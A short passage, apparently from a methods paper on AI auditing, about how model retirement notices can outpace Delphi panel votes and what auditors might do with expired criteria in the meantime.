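A new model could arrive before the panel can vote again. The notice that providers promise before retiring a generally available model ranges from none to six months. In both cases that Facchini could check, providers gave three months instead of the promised six. A conventional Delphi can easily take longer than that. The organiser should therefore keep a list of panellists willing to return, and decide in advance what auditors should do in the meantime. For example, auditors could keep using the expired criterion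 as long as they state in every report that relies on it that it has expired.
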